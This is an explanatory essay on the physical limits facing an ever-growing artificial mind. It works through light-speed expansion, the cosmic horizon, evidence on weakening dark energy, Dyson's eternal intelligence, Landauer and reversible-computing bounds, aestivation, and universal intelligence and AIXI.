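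Sandberg nevertheless thinks that much larger minds could remain unified. Human brains use fast, specialised systems for most perception and movement, and slower systems for overall control. A huge mind could have many more such levels, with local parts reacting in microseconds and the highest level taking hours or years to decide. It might still feel like one mind, since people tend to credit their conscious selves with what faster, unconscious systems have already done. Sandberg adds that people still feel like one person after surgeons cut the main connection between the halves of their brain.

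That last example also counts against the argument, because a feeling of unity doesn't prove that the parts share what they know. In experiments, the two halves of such a brain can respond to different information without either knowing what the other has seen.

A more useful test is whether the parts can share what they have learned before they have to act on it. By this test, a machine the size of the Earth's orbit could be one mind when it plans the next century, but would be more like a society of separate minds when it responds to a fault that will spread in seconds. It could become more unified by thinking more slowly. A mind that took a thousand times as long as ours over each thought could span 30 million kilometres and use far more memory and processing for each thought. It could keep growing, but each doubling of its width would halve the number of thoughts it could have as a whole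 each year.

An artificial superintelligence doesn't have to be one mind, since it is defined by comparison with large groups of experts, and a society of machines could outperform them too. Such a society could keep gaining members without slowing the others down. But the extra members wouldn't help with a proof in which every step depends on the one before, and a small, fast machine would finish it first.

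## How fast and how far new matter can be reached

A growing society of machines needs matter to build new members, and nothing can reach that matter faster than light. Suppose matter fills an endless space evenly, and the society spreads through it in all directions at a steady speed. Its volume then grows as the cube of the time *t*, and each year adds a thin shell to the outside. Dividing the shell's volume by the ball's volume gives a yearly growth rate of 3/*t*. The speed cancels out, so spreading faster makes the society larger at any given time but doesn't raise its percentage growth rate.

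| Years since expansion began | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | 39 years |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 260 years |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 260,000 years |

A machine that starts slowly can exceed these percentages for a while, but only until it has filled the region that light could have crossed since the start. The amount of matter in use can therefore keep growing forever, but not by a constant percentage, however small. Between year 1,000 and year 1 million, the machine becomes a billion times larger.

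Real matter is less evenly spread. The Milky Way's disc is only about a thousand light-years thick, so a machine spreading from the Earth would run short of new stars above and below it after several hundred years. Its growth would then follow *t*² until it reached the edge of the galaxy. The next large galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away.

### Economies too large for their atoms

Hanson's *Limits to growth* (2009) applied similar arithmetic to the world economy, which was doubling about every 15 years. At that rate, it would be 10^200 times larger after 10,000 years. The galaxy has about 10^70 atoms, so each would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) adds that every atom in the galaxy would have to support one person after 3,000 years. In that time, even light could cross only a small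 part of the galaxy.

Computing would reach a limit sooner because it grows faster. The same article cites a calculation by the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman that computing power could keep doubling at the pace of Moore's law for at most 600 years, even in a civilisation that spread at the speed of light.

Holden Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* assumes economic growth of only 2 per cent a year. After 8,200 years the economy would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size, or several of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy. Karnofsky thinks advanced AI could make the economy double every year, and it would then reach the same limit within about 250 years.

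These calculations count only the atoms in our galaxy, but unlimited matter would hardly change the result. Suppose all of space were as densely packed with atoms as water is, and ignore the gravity that would make it collapse. After about 10,400 years, an economy that spread at light speed and grew 2 per cent a year would need each atom to support an economy the size of today's world economy. With only our galaxy's atoms, it would reach that point after about 8,100 years.

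### Could the value of each atom keep rising?

Economists measure an economy by what people would pay for its products, which has no fixed relation to the number of atoms in them. Bryan Caplan made this point in reply to Hanson in Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009). Caplan imagined a universe containing one person and one very good virtual reality machine, in which that person is a god. That person might have an enormously high standard of living while using few atoms.

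Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, tested how good such experiences would have to be. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and that one person for every atom in the galaxy lives a whole year of such seconds. Growth of 2 per cent would produce that much value in about 9,000 years. Karnofsky gives 9,150, but he counts ten times too many seconds in a year. Another 1,200 years of this growth would require each person's year to become 20 billion times better.

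Karnofsky concedes this is not a proof. The example also relies on human ideas of a good life, and Hanson made a similar qualification in *The Age of Em*. According to Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, Hanson wrote that endless growth seems impossible "at least for value gains of human-like psychologies". An AI system might have very different values.

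Knowledge is easier to test, because a region's surface area limits how many bits it can hold. The surface of a machine expanding at light speed grows as *t*², so its maximum memory grows by a fraction 2/*t* a year, more slowly than its matter. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) cites an estimate of 2.4 × 10^21 bits for all the data in the human world. If that total grew by 2 per cent a year, it would exceed the machine's limit after about 10,300 years, whatever technology stored it.

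*Staving off cosmic Malthus* (2009) suggests turning atoms into photons and storing at least 10^30 bits in the frequency of each one. This figure looks far too high, since a photon with 10^30 distinguishable frequencies could hold only about 100 bits. Even if it were right, the Sun could store 10^97 bits, about 10^40 times what the solar system could store at one bit per atom. Growth of 2 per cent a year would use up that gain in about 4,700 years. The essay acknowledges that photons would only delay the limit.

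Larger minds might also make better use of each atom, but if value rose as any fixed power of the amount of matter, its yearly growth rate would still fall towards zero. A comment on *This Can't Go On* quotes Ord's 2009 suggestion that consciousness may have economies of scale, so that a mind with a million times the resources could be worth more than a million small ones. If value rose as the square of the amount of matter, for example, its yearly growth rate would be 6/*t* instead of 3/*t*.

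The number of possible thoughts can grow faster than memory. If memory grows as *t*², the number of states it could be in grows as 2 to the power of *t*², which is faster than any exponential. But the machine can be in only one state at a time and will never visit most of them. Value could keep growing exponentially if it depends on how many states the machine could choose from, but not if it depends on what the machine has actually stored or done.

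Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue in *What is the upper limit of value?* that value has a finite limit, though one far above the limit on economic growth. Minds are physical, so they can distinguish only a finite number of outcomes and can place only finite value on them. But a mind with ever more memory could distinguish ever more outcomes, so the argument also requires that only a finite part of the universe be within reach.

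### Launching probes to other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg calculated what it would take to send probes to every galaxy within range. Each probe would carry a replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself from the material it finds. The main design assumes a replicator of 30 grams, partly because a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that produces more acorns. A detailed design from 1980 gives an upper limit on its mass of 500 tonnes. A launcher in the solar system would accelerate the probes, so they would need rockets only to slow down on arrival.

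Power to launch the probes would come from a Dyson swarm built from Mercury. Machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet, use the power to mine material for more collectors, and use those to mine faster. If it took five years to turn rock into a working collector, the machines would take the whole planet apart in 31 years, doing most of the work in the last four. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the swarm would turn a third of the Sun's light into useful power and that half of this would become the probes' kinetic energy.

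| Rocket used for slowing down | Probe mass with a 30-gram replicator | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within range | Launch time with 30-gram replicators | Launch time with 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

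Nobody knows how to build a 30-gram replicator for this job, but even the times for the heaviest replicator are short compared with journeys of billions of years.

Dust is a more serious problem. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram would hit a probe with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that each probe could fold itself to a cross-section of one square centimetre, and find that about 31 launches would then produce one arrival at the greatest distance. Doubling the cross-section squares this number, to about 940. It also seems unlikely that the heavy probes could fold up so tightly, because a 15-tonne probe with that cross-section would be a rod about eight kilometres long, even if it were as dense as uranium. Real probes would probably need shields, which Armstrong and Sandberg mention but leave out of their calculations.

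### The cosmic horizon

The expansion of space limits how many galaxies a probe can reach. Gravity holds our small group of galaxies together, but the distances between groups are growing. Dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, will eventually make these distances double every 12 billion years if its density stays constant.

It helps to follow a light ray on a map that shows every galaxy at its present distance. If space already doubled every 12 billion years, the ray would cross 8.7 billion light-years of the map in the first 12 billion years, half as much in the next 12 billion, and half as much again in the next. It would never get beyond 17.3 billion light-years. In general, the distance it covers on the map is

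∫ *c* d*t*/*a*(*t*),

where *a*(*t*) is the size of space relative to today. If *a* grows exponentially, or as any power of time greater than 1, the total is finite even over infinite time. This greatest distance is the cosmic horizon.

*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the horizon at 16.5 billion light-years, taking into account that the expansion is not yet fully exponential. The region inside it contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5 per cent of those we can see. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph, are already outside the horizon. We see them by light that left them long ago, but nothing we send now can reach them.

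About three galaxies move out of reach every year, or only one part in five billion of the reachable matter. A delay of a million years would lose 0.02 per cent of that matter, and a delay of a billion years would lose about 20 per cent. Ord therefore thinks that even a long delay is worthwhile if it makes the ships slightly faster or safer. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our own group would still be reachable.

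Speed matters more than an early start, because the number of galaxies within range grows as the cube of the speed. Ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies as ships travelling close to the speed of light. A coasting ship loses speed as space expands, so it can go further if it stops along the way and accelerates again. Armstrong and Sandberg's slowest probes would coast about 4 billion light-years, but ships that kept travelling at half the speed of light could go about twice as far and reach about eight times as many galaxies.

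If results had to be sent home, a machine could use only matter within half the distance to the horizon, a region with about 2 billion galaxies. Outposts farther away could keep working, but their results would never reach home.

All 20 billion reachable galaxies would provide only about ten orders of magnitude more resources than one galaxy. Effective compute grows that much in ten years at its present rate. Matter beyond the horizon would make no difference, however much there is, so a machine could have unlimited matter only if it found a source inside the horizon or the expansion of the universe stopped accelerating. Ord mentions dark energy as a possible source, because its total amount grows as space expands, but nobody knows how to extract usable energy from it.

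### Is dark energy weakening?

Ord's figures assume that the density of dark energy never changes. Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density, which equals −1 if the density is constant. To look for changes they usually fit

*w* = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*),

where *w*₀ is today's value and *w*ₐ measures how it changes as space expands.

The strongest evidence that dark energy's density is changing comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps distant galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies with a slightly preferred spacing, which astronomers use to measure how space has expanded. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026) reports that DESI's first results, in 2024, used 6 million galaxies and its 2025 results used 14 million. Combined with the microwave background and one set of supernovae, the 2025 results differed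 from a constant density by 4.2 sigma. If the density were constant, a difference that large would occur by chance about once in 40,000. Physicists usually ask for 5 sigma, or about once in 2 million.

The evidence now looks weaker. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) reports that recalibrating the supernovae reduced the significance from 4.2 sigma to 3.3. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (2026) found that leaving out nearby supernovae greatly weakened the signal in DESI's first data, which suggests that errors in measuring them could cause much of it. *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026) discusses an analysis that found no evidence that dark energy changes over time.

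Supernovae can't explain the whole signal, though, because DESI and the microwave background give 3.1 sigma without them. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026), which adds measurements from light absorbed by distant hydrogen, reports 2.7 sigma. Lea (2026) reports in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* that a catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae also points towards changing dark energy. The astrophysicist Catherine Heymans told Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, that she was "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. Together, the measurements are a strong hint, but not proof, that dark energy is weakening.

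Even a confirmed weakening would not let us predict the distant future, because the formula used to describe it only summarises the past. The fits generally give a *w*₀ above −1 and a negative *w*ₐ. With *w*₀ = −0.8 and *w*ₐ = −0.6, the formula gives *w* = −0.2 when distances have doubled and *w* = 5.2 when they are eleven times as large as today, a pressure that no ordinary form of energy could have.

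### What each outcome would mean for a growing machine

| Dark energy in the long run | Expansion | Matter within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Constant density (*w* = −1) | Becomes exponential | About 20 billion galaxies |
| Weakens slowly (*w* between −1 and −1/3) | Keeps accelerating | More, but still finite |
| Fades quickly (*w* above −1/3) | Slows down | No fixed limit |
| Strengthens (*w* below −1) | Becomes infinite in a finite time | Finite |
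| Becomes negative | Reverses | Finite |

A slow weakening of dark energy would help only a little. If *w* stayed at −0.8 from now on, light could reach galaxies that are now about 24 billion light-years away, which would put about three times as many within range. A study reported in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) found that the expansion is still speeding up, so any weakening has not yet gone far enough to remove the horizon.

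If dark energy kept strengthening, it would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms. The DESI fits put *w* below −1 in the past but above it today, so they don't point to this outcome. If dark energy's density became negative, galaxies would eventually move closer together, but the machine would have only a finite time before everything collapsed. Schilling describes such a collapse as a remote possibility.

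The machine could reach unlimited matter only if dark energy faded rapidly. *The expanding universe* (2017) shows that a universe containing only matter has no cosmic horizon, so light can eventually reach any galaxy. But even then the machine would grow slowly. Distances between galaxies in such a universe grow as *t*^(2/3), so the distance light covers, with the expansion factored out, grows as *t*^(1/3) in the long run. The number of galaxies within reach therefore grows only in proportion to *t*, whereas it would grow as *t*³ in a space that doesn't expand. A machine that had taken a trillion years to reach its galaxies would need roughly another trillion to double their number.

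Ord doubts that even this would provide unlimited resources. Many physicists suspect that ordinary matter eventually decays, although nobody has observed this. If it does decay, later expeditions would find little except stray particles and faint light, and might use more energy collecting these than they gained. Ord adds that in a large enough universe the machine would eventually meet other expanding civilisations on every side, which would leave it with a finite share of the matter.

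## Whether the total amount of computation can be infinite

A machine with a finite share of matter could still perform infinitely many operations if each took less energy than the one before. In 1979 Freeman Dyson argued that this would be possible in a universe that expanded and cooled forever. His scheme is now called Dyson's eternal intelligence.

### Thinking ever more slowly

Dyson assumed that thought depends on a mind's structure, not its material, so that a mind could move into a colder body and work the same way but more slowly. At half the temperature, each thought would take twice as long and give off half as much heat. A person gives off about 200 watts at 300 kelvin, and Dyson counted one thought per second, or about 200 joules per thought. At 3 kelvin, the same mind would take 100 seconds and give off about 2 joules for each thought.

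Cooling alone is not enough, because cold matter radiates heat poorly. When the temperature halves, a mind's heat output falls to a quarter, but the maximum heat that a fixed number of electrons can radiate falls to an eighth. Below some temperature, the mind would therefore produce heat faster than it could lose it. Dyson's solution was for the mind to hibernate, thinking for a while and then switching off while its radiator shed the accumulated heat.

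In Dyson's worked example, each time the universe becomes 256 times older, the society lowers its temperature to an eighth of what it was and spends an eighth as much of its time awake. Its average rate of thought falls to 1/64, but the new period lasts 256 times as long, so it contains four times as many thoughts. Each thought uses an eighth of the energy, so the period uses half as much energy as the one before.

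| Period | Age of the universe at the end, compared with today | Thoughts, compared with the first period | Share of the original energy used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 65,536 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 17 million | 16 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 4.3 billion | 64 | 1/16 |

Infinitely many thoughts use only the original store of energy in total, because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on the energy the Sun gives off in a few hours.

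Such a society would also need a growing memory to avoid repeating itself. Dyson suggested storing data in quantities such as the angle between two stars, which astronomers could measure more precisely as the universe expanded. If the precision grew in proportion to the universe's age, each period in the table would add eight bits per angle. New knowledge would accumulate without limit, though extremely slowly.

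### Krauss and Starkman's objections

In 1999 Krauss and Starkman replied in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that the scheme fails in any universe that expands forever. A sleeping society needs an alarm clock, and a clock that produces heat also has a minimum working temperature. Even a clock that used no energy while it waited would eventually break by chance, with nobody awake to repair it. The society would also lose thermal contact with its surroundings, because the microwave background thins out so fast that any object will only ever absorb a finite number of its photons.

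Another objection is that, in quantum mechanics, a finite object has separate energy levels, including a lowest one. Each erasure gives off heat, which leaves the object at a lower level. Once the temperature is far below the gap between the lowest level and the next, the object is frozen in its lowest state and can't process anything.

In *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, Dyson (2001) accepted this for a digital machine, which stores data in discrete states with fixed gaps between them. His counterexample was the Black Cloud of Fred Hoyle's novel, a living cloud of dust grains that interact through electric and magnetic forces. The cloud would expand as it cooled. The number of quantum states available to each grain grows as the cloud's width to the power 3/2, so if the cloud becomes four times as wide, each grain has eight times as many states, or three more bits. Dyson concluded that analog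 life could last forever, although digital life must end.

This reply depends on the cloud continuing to grow, rather than on the difference between digital and analog. Krauss and Starkman's argument about energy levels applies to machines of fixed size, so it does not rule out a machine that expands forever. Such a machine would need unlimited room, and nobody has shown how a cloud of dust could think or correct its errors.

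### Why an accelerating universe has a lowest temperature

Dyson's 1979 calculation left out dark energy, which astronomers discovered two decades later. If its density stays constant, the cosmic horizon settles at a fixed distance, and physicists expect the horizon to give off faint heat, much as a black hole does. Quantum fields fluctuate even in empty space, and the fluctuations on either side of the horizon are correlated. An observer inside has no access to the other side, and without it the fluctuations nearby look like random heat. The temperature is

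*T* = *ħH*/2π*k*,

where *H* is the expansion rate. If distances double every 12 billion years, *H* is 1.8 × 10^-18 per second and *T* is 2.2 × 10^-30 kelvin. Nobody has observed this radiation, whose typical wavelength would be longer than the distance to the horizon.

The microwave background is now at 2.7 kelvin, and its temperature halves each time cosmic distances double. It will reach the minimum after about 100 halvings, or 1.2 trillion years. Ćirković and Radujkov, in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, get a similar figure but point out that decaying matter and evaporating black holes could keep space warmer for far longer.

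A lowest temperature defeats Dyson's scheme because the energy per thought stops falling. A society that started at 300 kelvin and followed the table would reach the minimum after about 35 periods, with roughly one part in 30 billion of its energy left. By then it would have had about 10^39 seconds' worth of human experience. After that, every thought would use the same amount of energy, so the remaining energy would be enough for only a finite number of thoughts.

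The horizon also limits memory. Its entropy is about 4 × 10^122 bits by the formula that Noyes and Lindesay use in *Scientific Eschatology*. *An Observer in de Sitter Space, and Rereading Everett* (2026) gives a rounder figure of 10^120 and says the meaning of this entropy is still obscure. If this entropy counts all the states the region can be in, Dyson's star angles can't store more than that, an expanding cloud eventually runs out of room, and the region as a whole must return to earlier states, as any finite memory does.

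Krauss and Starkman rule out drawing energy from the horizon's heat, because cooling something below the horizon's temperature takes more free energy than can be recovered when it warms back up. Noyes and Lindesay suggest that a society could get endless energy by focusing this heat on a boiler hotter than the horizon and running an engine from the boiler, but heat does not flow by itself from a colder source to a hotter boiler.

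All of this depends on dark energy staying constant. If it slowly weakens, the horizon can keep receding and its temperature can keep falling. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* finds that life could persist indefinitely in some universes that accelerate without a cosmological constant. Current hints that dark energy is weakening are too uncertain to show whether our universe is one of them.

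*Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* describes John Barrow and Sigbjørn Hervik's argument that if space expands slightly faster in some directions than in others, the resulting temperature differences could power a computer for as long as desired. But Ćirković and Radujkov note that constant dark energy smooths out such differences.

### A total for the future

In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman calculated how much information a civilisation could process in a universe with constant dark energy. They imagined the civilisation sending out an expanding shell of self-replicating machines at nearly the speed of light. The machines would turn any matter they found into radiation, perhaps by making tiny black holes that evaporate at once, and beam it home.

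Energy can return only from within half the distance to the horizon, which is an eighth of the volume. The expansion of space also stretches the radiation, so on average only an eighth of its energy arrives. The civilisation therefore collects 1/64 of the energy in the matter now inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. Processing a bit at the lowest temperature takes *kT* ln 2 of energy. This calculation uses a slightly higher temperature, which gives 2.6 × 10^-53 joules per bit. The collected energy is then enough to process 1.35 × 10^120 bits.

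Leaving the machines where they are and sending home only their results would not help. The machines would avoid losing energy in transit, but they would have limited time to compute before their messages could no longer reach home. Krauss and Starkman found that such machines would process about a sixth as much information as if the energy were sent home. If dark energy grew stronger, the limit would be much lower, and computing early and far from home would be better because the horizon would be getting hotter.

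Their limit of 600 years on Moore's law follows from this total. Doubling every 18 months makes 400 doublings in 600 years, and 2^400 is 2.6 × 10^120. This calculation overestimates the time because it starts from a single operation. Starting from 10^31 operations, Lloyd's estimate for the world's computers over two years around 2001, computing would reach the total in about 440 years.

### Lloyd's total for the past

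Lloyd's estimate that the universe could have performed 10^120 operations so far answers a different question, though the result looks the same. Lloyd took all the energy in the matter within the horizon, applied the Margolus–Levitin bound and multiplied by the age of the universe. The total is roughly (*t*/*t*ₚ)², where *t* is the universe's age and *t*ₚ is the Planck time, 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds, at which gravity and quantum effects become equally strong.

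In this formula, a universe twice as old could have performed four times as many operations, because it has had twice as much time and twice as much matter has come into view. The formula gives the total up to a given time and sets no maximum. Constant dark energy would eventually end this pattern of growth, because new matter would stop coming within reach.

The two calculations also count different things. Lloyd counted changes of state, which need energy but don't have to use it up. Krauss and Starkman's main figure counts bits that each turn some energy into heat. Their totals are close because each is roughly the square of a time divided by the Planck time. Lloyd's time is the age of the universe and Krauss and Starkman's is 1/*H*, which happen to be about the same today but would be very different a trillion years from now.

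### How much reversible computing can rescue

Reversible computing weakens the limit on future computation, because a reversible operation has no minimum heat output. Suppose a machine's first step takes one second and gives off one unit of heat. If every step takes twice as long as the last and gives off half as much heat, infinitely many steps give off 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 units in total. This works even at a fixed temperature, so a minimum temperature alone doesn't rule out infinite computation.

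Errors do more damage, because they depend on time as well as on the number of steps. If the machine's memory suffers one error every million seconds, the 21st step lasts longer than that, and the number of errors doubles with each step from then on. Correcting each error takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) point out in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that, with a constant rate of errors, each operation has a duration that wastes the least energy, because faster operations lose more to friction and slower ones need more corrections.

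Heavier parts and higher barriers make errors rarer but not impossible, because quantum tunneling lets particles cross a barrier even near absolute zero. With a fixed lowest temperature and a finite energy store, the machine can make only a finite number of corrections, so it eventually fails. The total number of operations can still be far larger than Krauss and Starkman's figure suggests. If only one operation in 10^15 led to an erasure, 1.35 × 10^120 erasures would support about 10^135 operations.

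Krauss and Starkman conceded in 1999 that, on some assumptions about heat loss, a reversible machine could perform infinitely many operations with finite energy. But they argued that a finite memory allows only finitely many different computations, and that a mind observing the world must erase some of its memory to make room for new observations. "Eternal reshuffling of the same data" did not seem to them to count as life. Their argument holds for a machine with a fixed memory, however the temperature changes.

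### Does it pay to wait for a colder universe?

A civilisation with a finite store of energy might get more computation out of it by waiting until the universe is colder. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) suggests that we may see no aliens because advanced civilisations gathered their resources early and are sleeping until then. The paper calls this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer.

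Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature. As the universe cools from today's 3 kelvin to an estimated minimum of 2.67 × 10^-30 kelvin, the number of bits that can be erased per joule rises about 10^30-fold. At that minimum, the mass-energy of the Earth could erase more bits than the mass-energy of the whole observable universe could today.

A working machine also warms itself, however. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies, about 330 million light-years across. Using just one watt would keep it at 2.8 × 10^-11 kelvin, ten billion billion times the minimum temperature. Using energy more slowly keeps it colder, but using it 10,000 times more slowly yields only ten times as many erasures in total.

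The table shows what the civilisation could do with the energy of about 2 × 10^45 kilograms of matter.

| Plan | Working temperature | Total erasures | Gain over erasing at 3 kelvin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase at today's background temperature | 3 K | 6 × 10^84 | 1 |
| Finish within 10^33 years, in case protons decay | 7.6 × 10^-6 K | 2 × 10^90 | 400,000 |
| Work at 10^-8 kelvin | 10^-8 K | 2 × 10^93 | 300 million |
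| Work close to the minimum | 10^-30 K | 2 × 10^115 | 3 × 10^30 |

The paper gives only 10^80 erasures for the second plan, which is inconsistent with the plan's energy and temperature. Sandberg and colleagues call the third plan more realistic than the last because tunnelling causes more errors than heat does below 10^-8 kelvin, so further cooling no longer makes the memory more reliable. At 10^-30 kelvin, the whole supercluster would need about 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from one erased bit, so the last plan would take more than 10^130 years. The full gain of 10^30 therefore requires matter that lasts that long. If protons decay after 10^33 years, waiting increases the total computation by a factor of several hundred thousand.

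Bennett and colleagues object that there is no need to wait for the universe to cool. Landauer's limit gives the minimum energy needed to move entropy into surroundings that are already at their maximum entropy for their energy, such as the microwave background. Most matter today is far below its maximum, and it can absorb one bit of erased information for every bit of entropy it falls short, whatever the temperature of the microwave background.

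An engine running between two tanks of water, one at 400 kelvin under pressure and one frozen at 200 kelvin, can power a machine that erases bits and puts the waste heat into the colder tank. Assuming for simplicity that each tank takes 1,000 joules to warm by one degree at any temperature, the machine can run until both are at 300 kelvin. Their total entropy has then risen by 1,000 × ln(300²/(400 × 200)), or about 118 joules per kelvin, which allows at most 1.2 × 10^25 bit erasures, regardless of the temperature of space.

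Sandberg and colleagues' argument holds only for an energy store that can supply work but can't absorb entropy. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting for the universe to cool would increase a civilisation's total computation only after the civilisation had taken control of all the matter within reach, stopped it from mixing with the background and used up every difference of temperature or composition inside it.

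Once that has happened, patience does help. If a body at temperature *T*ᵣ has a constant heat capacity *C* and the background is at *T*, the heat flowing out of the body can pay for

*N* = (*C*/*k* ln 2)(*T*ᵣ/*T* − 1 − ln(*T*ᵣ/*T*))

erasures. One tank at 300 kelvin could pay for about 10^28 against a 3-kelvin sky. Against a sky at 2.67 × 10^-30 kelvin, the formula gives about 10^58. A civilisation that used the difference at once and then let the tank cool along with the sky would get almost nothing more, because the tank would never again be much warmer than its surroundings.

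The objection therefore removes the reason for aliens to be asleep today, but much of the gain from computing later, when the universe is colder, remains. A careful civilisation could compute now, using its matter's spare capacity to hold entropy, and still collect that gain later. It is uncertain for other reasons whether the gain exists. For example, the estimate assumes that light behaves as usual near 10^-30 kelvin, but experiments have not ruled out a photon mass large enough to matter at such low energies.

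### Infinite computation in a finite time

Some proposals try to fit infinitely many operations into a finite time. The simplest is an imaginary computer called a Zeno machine, which takes one second for its first step, half a second for the next, a quarter for the one after, and so on. It would finish infinitely many steps in two seconds. But after about 144 halvings, a step would be shorter than the Planck time. By the Margolus–Levitin bound, faster steps need more energy, and the energy needed at that point would be enough to form a black hole in so small a region, so no known physics allows the machine to continue.

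The cosmologist Frank Tipler suggested that if the universe stopped expanding and collapsed, its energy density would rise without limit, and computation might speed up enough for infinitely many thoughts to occur before the end. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* (Beenakker, 2007) explains that Tipler built a physical theory of God on the premise that the universe will process an infinite amount of information.

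Lloyd calculates that in a collapsing universe full of radiation, the available energy grows as 1/√*t*, where *t* is the time left, so the total number of operations is only twice what it would have been at the initial speed. An infinite total requires energy that grows at least as fast as 1/*t*. Tipler hoped to get the extra energy from a collapse that went faster in some directions than in others. That might be enough in theory, but Lloyd thinks quantum gravity probably prevents an infinite total anyway. There is also no evidence that the universe will collapse. Its expansion is speeding up, and Beenakker reports that most cosmologists would expect its total computation to be finite.

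Using a rotating black hole as a hypercomputer would only shorten the user's wait. The computer outside the hole would still have to run forever, and nobody knows whether the hole's interior survives the radiation falling into it.

*Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) studies how far motion and gravity can shorten a user's wait for a computer's result. A traveller who accelerates hard ages more slowly than a computer at home, but acceleration also makes empty space appear hot to the traveller, which is called the Unruh effect. The paper uses this effect to bound how much the wait can be shortened. It also describes a loophole in which a user who consisted purely of information could travel as a signal at the speed of light and experience no wait, although the computer would still have to do every step of the work.

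Dyson mentions another route, through analog computing. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that a wave obeying simple equations can focus on a point where its strength is a number that no digital computer can calculate. However, learning the whole number would require measuring it to infinitely many digits. The theorem also assumes a perfectly smooth wave, while real light comes in photons.

### If the matter never runs out

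Unlimited matter changes the answer differently in each possible future.

| Future of space | With a finite store of matter | With matter that never runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Cools towards absolute zero | Infinite only if a scheme like Dyson's works | Infinite operations and unlimited memory |
| Constant dark energy | Finite | Infinite operations, but finite memory |
| Collapses | Finite, unless Tipler is right | Still finite, unless Tipler is right |

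In a universe that cools towards absolute zero, a machine with an endless supply of matter wouldn't need Dyson's scheme. It could compute at a steady speed and temperature, and its total computation would grow without limit. Most of Krauss and Starkman's objections would also no longer apply, because new matter would provide new energy levels and blank memory, and some parts of the machine could keep running to repair the clocks.

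Krauss and Starkman doubted that a machine could have an endless supply of matter even without a horizon, because expansion thins matter out faster than the machine can gather it. They modelled machines that scoop matter from a thin, even background or pull it in by gravity. Probes aimed at galaxies, which don't thin out, might do better, and a society that used matter where it found it wouldn't have to bring it all home. Without a horizon, its members could keep exchanging messages, though with ever longer delays.

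Constant dark energy is harder to overcome, because it limits how much matter can exist in one region. *What does it mean to have a quantum gravitational theory of de Sitter Space?* (2026) explains that any object inside the horizon has a maximum mass, and that the region has the most entropy when it is empty. General relativity puts that maximum at about 4 × 10^52 kilograms. Adding matter up to this limit would shrink the horizon and reduce the total entropy by a third.

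A machine supplied from a source inside the horizon would therefore have to throw matter out as fast as it arrived and let the expansion carry it away. With one watt of fresh free energy, it could erase at most about 5 × 10^52 bits per second at the lowest temperature. It could do so forever, so its total computation would be infinite, but its memory could never exceed about 4 × 10^122 bits.

A machine with endless fuel also has no reason to wait for the universe to cool, because it can erase bits faster with hot radiators. At 2.2 × 10^-30 kelvin, a square metre of radiator could support only one bit erasure about every 5 × 10^65 years.

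In a collapsing universe, computation is limited by the time left before the collapse ends, and adding matter shortens that time. Adding enough matter quickly enough could even stop an expanding universe from expanding and make it collapse.

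## What more computation adds to intelligence

A machine could perform infinitely many operations and still become only slightly more intelligent, if each extra operation adds less than the one before. The gain from more computation depends on how intelligence is measured and on how well the machine's programs use the extra computation.

### Universal intelligence and AIXI

Legg and Hutter define universal intelligence as an agent's average performance over all computable tasks:

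Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*).

Here *π* is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect from that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. An environment that needs a 20-bit program counts about a thousandth as much as one that needs a 10-bit program.

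The weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score more than 1. AIXI has the highest possible score. It starts by giving each environment the weight 2^(−*K*). After every observation, it multiplies each environment's weight by the probability of that observation in that environment. It then uses the new weights to choose the action with the highest expected future reward across all environments.

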